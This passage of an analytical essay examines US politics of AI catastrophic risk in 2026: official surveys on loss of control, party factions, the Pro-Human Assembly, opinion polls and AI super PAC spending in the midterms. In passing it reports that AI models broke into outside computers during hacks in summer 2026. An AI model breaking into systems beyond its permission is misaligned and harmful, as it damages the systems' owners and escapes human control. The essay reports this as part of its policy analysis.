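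Loss of control is also harder to prove. IST's respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39 percent on each side. Several added that the government had no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. They also complained that agencies lacked the staff to test models themselves and had to rely on what vendors told them. An official who suspects that a system is slipping out of control would have to persuade superiors with evidence supplied largely by the company that built it.

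Those superiors have made their wishes clear. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to report every month on how fast its leading projects were deploying AI, so an officer who privately fears losing control of AI will still have to explain a delay. Trump called the danger a hoax in September, and Anthropic's experience was a warning to anyone who wanted to negotiate limits. Unsurprisingly, people were franker in a confidential survey. IST observes that its respondents' strong support for mandatory rules has led to few public calls for them. Some respondents, though IST does not report how many, have left government, so they are free to speak but no longer make decisions there.

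But fear of the boss cannot be the whole explanation, because many respondents were themselves torn between speed and safety. Asked to choose, 32 percent leaned toward safety, 29 percent toward speed, and 38 percent wanted a balance. While 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the proposed safeguards, and 54 percent expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely. One person can hold all these views, and someone who thinks both that AI may well escape human control and that China will not stop has little reason to press for a slowdown at home. Nathan Sears described two stories that compete for influence inside a government, and officials in this survey often seem drawn to both.

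The simplest of these obstacles to fix would be the lack of an agency responsible for loss of control, since a president can assign that responsibility by signing an order. In its report, due around February 2027, the Super Intelligence Force could recommend an agency for the job and propose giving it the power to inspect companies' systems before release. Because an intelligence chief is helping to lead the force, it should at least be able to find out what the intelligence agencies privately think.

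## Republicans, Democrats and their voters

In their July 2024 party platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which they called dangerous and accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. They wanted to replace it with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term. Democrats approved their own platform in August, defending Biden's record on AI and promising to continue his work. Neither party discussed human extinction or losing control of AI in its platform. Republicans objected to the order's politics and did not specifically object to its reports on biological weapons or hacking.

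Outside Washington, Democratic and Republican officeholders moved closer together on AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, which cut the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

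Officials in both parties expected similar effects from AI but differed more over what government should do. Most expected more surveillance (83 percent) and more misinformation (69 percent), and the policy they liked best was stricter data privacy. Republicans who came to support regulation in 2023 may well have been thinking about privacy. The survey is good evidence that Republican officeholders had no fixed objection to regulating AI, but it offers little evidence of how they saw catastrophic risk. About half the officials said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI.

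### Republican factions

Technology investors who want little regulation, such as David Sacks, have had the most influence on Trump's AI policy. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, made a moral case for their position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that slowing AI will lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented.

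Andreessen's argument works only if the danger from AI is almost zero, as he believes it is. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year. A one-year delay would then lead to a million deaths, but it would save more lives than that on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 8,000. In another essay that year, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", on the grounds that a machine does not want anything. The hacks of summer 2026 weaken that reasoning, because the models broke into outside computers whether or not they wanted anything in his sense.

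Populists such as Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, and Senator Josh Hawley fear what AI will do to ordinary people's work and standing. In a September 2025 speech, Hawley attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, saying that it rejects the worth of the common man and concentrates power in a small elite (summarized in his office's *ICYMI*, 2025). This objection would still apply if engineers could control AI completely, because an obedient superintelligence would give its owners more power than ever.

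China hawks agree with the investors that the United States must stay ahead, but they are much more willing to tell companies what to do. Republican Senator Jim Banks, for example, proposed making chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the measure, and Congress left it out of the defense policy act in December 2025. The factions overlap, since Bannon is about as hostile to China as anyone in the party.

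### Democratic factions

Many Democrats concentrate on jobs, electricity bills, children and discrimination. Some people who share these priorities also distrust warnings about extinction. According to Axios, they see talk of doom as another form of industry hype, since a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. That may explain why an executive would give such a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. The better argument for this faction's priorities is that lawmakers can measure layoffs and rising electricity prices, and voters will notice if lawmakers address them.

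Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. They also talk often about jobs, so their faction overlaps with the first. Sanders's case is as much about democracy as about survival. Axios quotes him saying that the future of humanity should not rest with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and he would presumably object to their control even if they were careful.

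Moderate Democrats worry more about driving the industry away, but they can accept rules on catastrophic risk that cost the industry little. In 2024, California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their cost and size rather than on how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a milder law that relied mainly on disclosure.

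### The Pro-Human Assembly

In January 2026, about 90 political and community leaders met in secret in New Orleans at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute. They included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge story reposted by the Institute for Family Studies. In March, the Future of Life Institute published the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House called its work doomerism that would help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

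The institute then held a public Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax. Sanders and Bannon spoke. Axios had announced that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, would join them. The other guests included clergy, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

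Sanders and Bannon agreed that the technology companies had too much power, and both wanted tougher restrictions. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and Bannon said citizens would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the entire American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and deny the party chips and access to American technology. A president could try to combine the two policies by offering to relax chip controls in return for a treaty, but only if he were willing to sell the chips, which Bannon opposed. They differed because Sanders regards superintelligence as a danger whoever builds it,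 which makes China a necessary partner, while Bannon regards China as one of the main dangers.

Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about who should act. Sanders had a bill, while Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Executive action depended on Trump, who had just rejected the warning. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but no comparably senior Republican did. House leaders were preparing a vote that week on a bill to protect households from the energy costs of new data centers.

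### What voters say

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI development in the United States was moving too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

People who say AI is developing "too fast" can mean many things, and someone who has never thought about extinction can easily give the same answer as Coxon. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a Minnesota truck driver who mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up *The Terminator*. They also spoke to a Utah teacher who was worried about children and privacy.

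When Quinnipiac University asked directly about human survival that month, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten it, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) by the research publication Our World in Data. The article compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them.

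The 73 percent figure measures concern, not how likely respondents think the danger is. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about a one-in-a-thousand chance, and saying so commits a respondent to nothing. The question also mentions the danger, so the figure includes people who would never have raised it themselves. If both polls are roughly right, at least one person in eleven is concerned about human survival but doesn't think AI is moving too fast.

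In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump and Speaker Johnson put those goals in the opposite order. However, respondents could call every goal important, so the poll doesn't show how many would give up part of the American lead for more human control.

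The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to testing such choices. It is an advocacy poll, since the institute campaigns for AI safeguards, and its 1,007 likely voters came from opt-in online panels. They were interviewed on June 10 and 11, before the summer's hacks. Respondents chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78 percent to 8. They also chose standards, by 66 percent to 21, over a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. But when the only alternative to that ban was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. Sanders's position therefore has wide support mainly when voters see no milder option.

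| Survey | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues, local officials, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 56% | 75% | 43% |
| Hatz and colleagues, local officials, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 74% | 84% | 68% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy), likely voters, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 61% | 52% |
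| Same poll | The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Same poll | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| Same poll | Congress should bar states from regulating AI | 16% | 16% | 20% |

The near-unanimous agreement about control is probably overstated. The institute asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and respondents tend to agree with what a pollster reads to them, especially when it sounds like common sense, as the need for an off switch does. The small gap between the parties is more believable, because this tendency should affect Democrats and Republicans about equally.

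The polls also conflict on age. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. The two polls asked different questions and recruited people differently, but such a large conflict is a reason to distrust detailed breakdowns of who is worried.

### Rival money in the midterms

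Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

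Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so the money divided AI companies more than it divided the parties.

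The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on catastrophic AI risk. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result doesn't show whether voters cared about catastrophic risk, because both leading candidates promised to address it.

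After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the industry had realized how unpopular AI was. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in the general election was in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad that praised AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for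 their benefit". The Republican the group supported also lost.

Supporters of regulation had mixed results. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his House seat. It also spent $960,000 in a primary to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, who won the nomination and then lost in November.

None of this shows much about AI, because Democrats won control of both chambers and took Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so a Republican with AI money could have lost for many reasons. A high success rate would also have meant little. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

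### Extinction, jobs and data centers

The clearest votes on AI were about data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. No comparable evidence exists for extinction risk, because no state held a referendum on superintelligence and exit pollsters combined AI and data centers in a single question.

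Opposition to data centers may still be partly opposition to AI. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning data centers in their area and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57 percent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would have to follow rules on safety, security, extreme risks and job protection. Those rules would not have addressed electricity, water or noise, so about a third of the ban's supporters seem to have objected at least partly to what the AI systems would do. However, the package included worker retraining, so fear for jobs could explain the change as well as fear of catastrophe.

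Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Many voters probably share all these complaints. But candidates and voters showed concern about data centers and jobs much more clearly than fear of extinction, and it is hard to identify a race that this fear decided.

### Whether the issue is becoming partisan

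Voters have mostly not divided along party lines over AI risk. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points on whether AI is moving too fast, but most people in both groups gave the same answer. The parties' supporters differ more over the environment and competition with China.

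Party leaders are further apart than their voters. Trump and Johnson mostly oppose binding rules, while Democratic leaders are competing to propose them. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that once politicians split over an issue, voters tend to adopt their own party's position. This happened with climate change. In 1997, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say that global warming had begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

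Trump called both AI and climate change hoaxes. AP-NORC began interviewing people ten days later, and 54 percent of Republicans still said AI was moving too fast, though ten days is not long for opinions to change. AI also differs from climate change in ways that could slow a partisan split. AI companies fund campaigns in both parties, Bannon gives Republicans a way to oppose the industry without agreeing with liberals, and data centers anger people in conservative towns.

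If Trump opposes an AI safety bill from the new Democratic majorities in 2027, Republican voters who want AI under human control will have to choose between that view and supporting the president.
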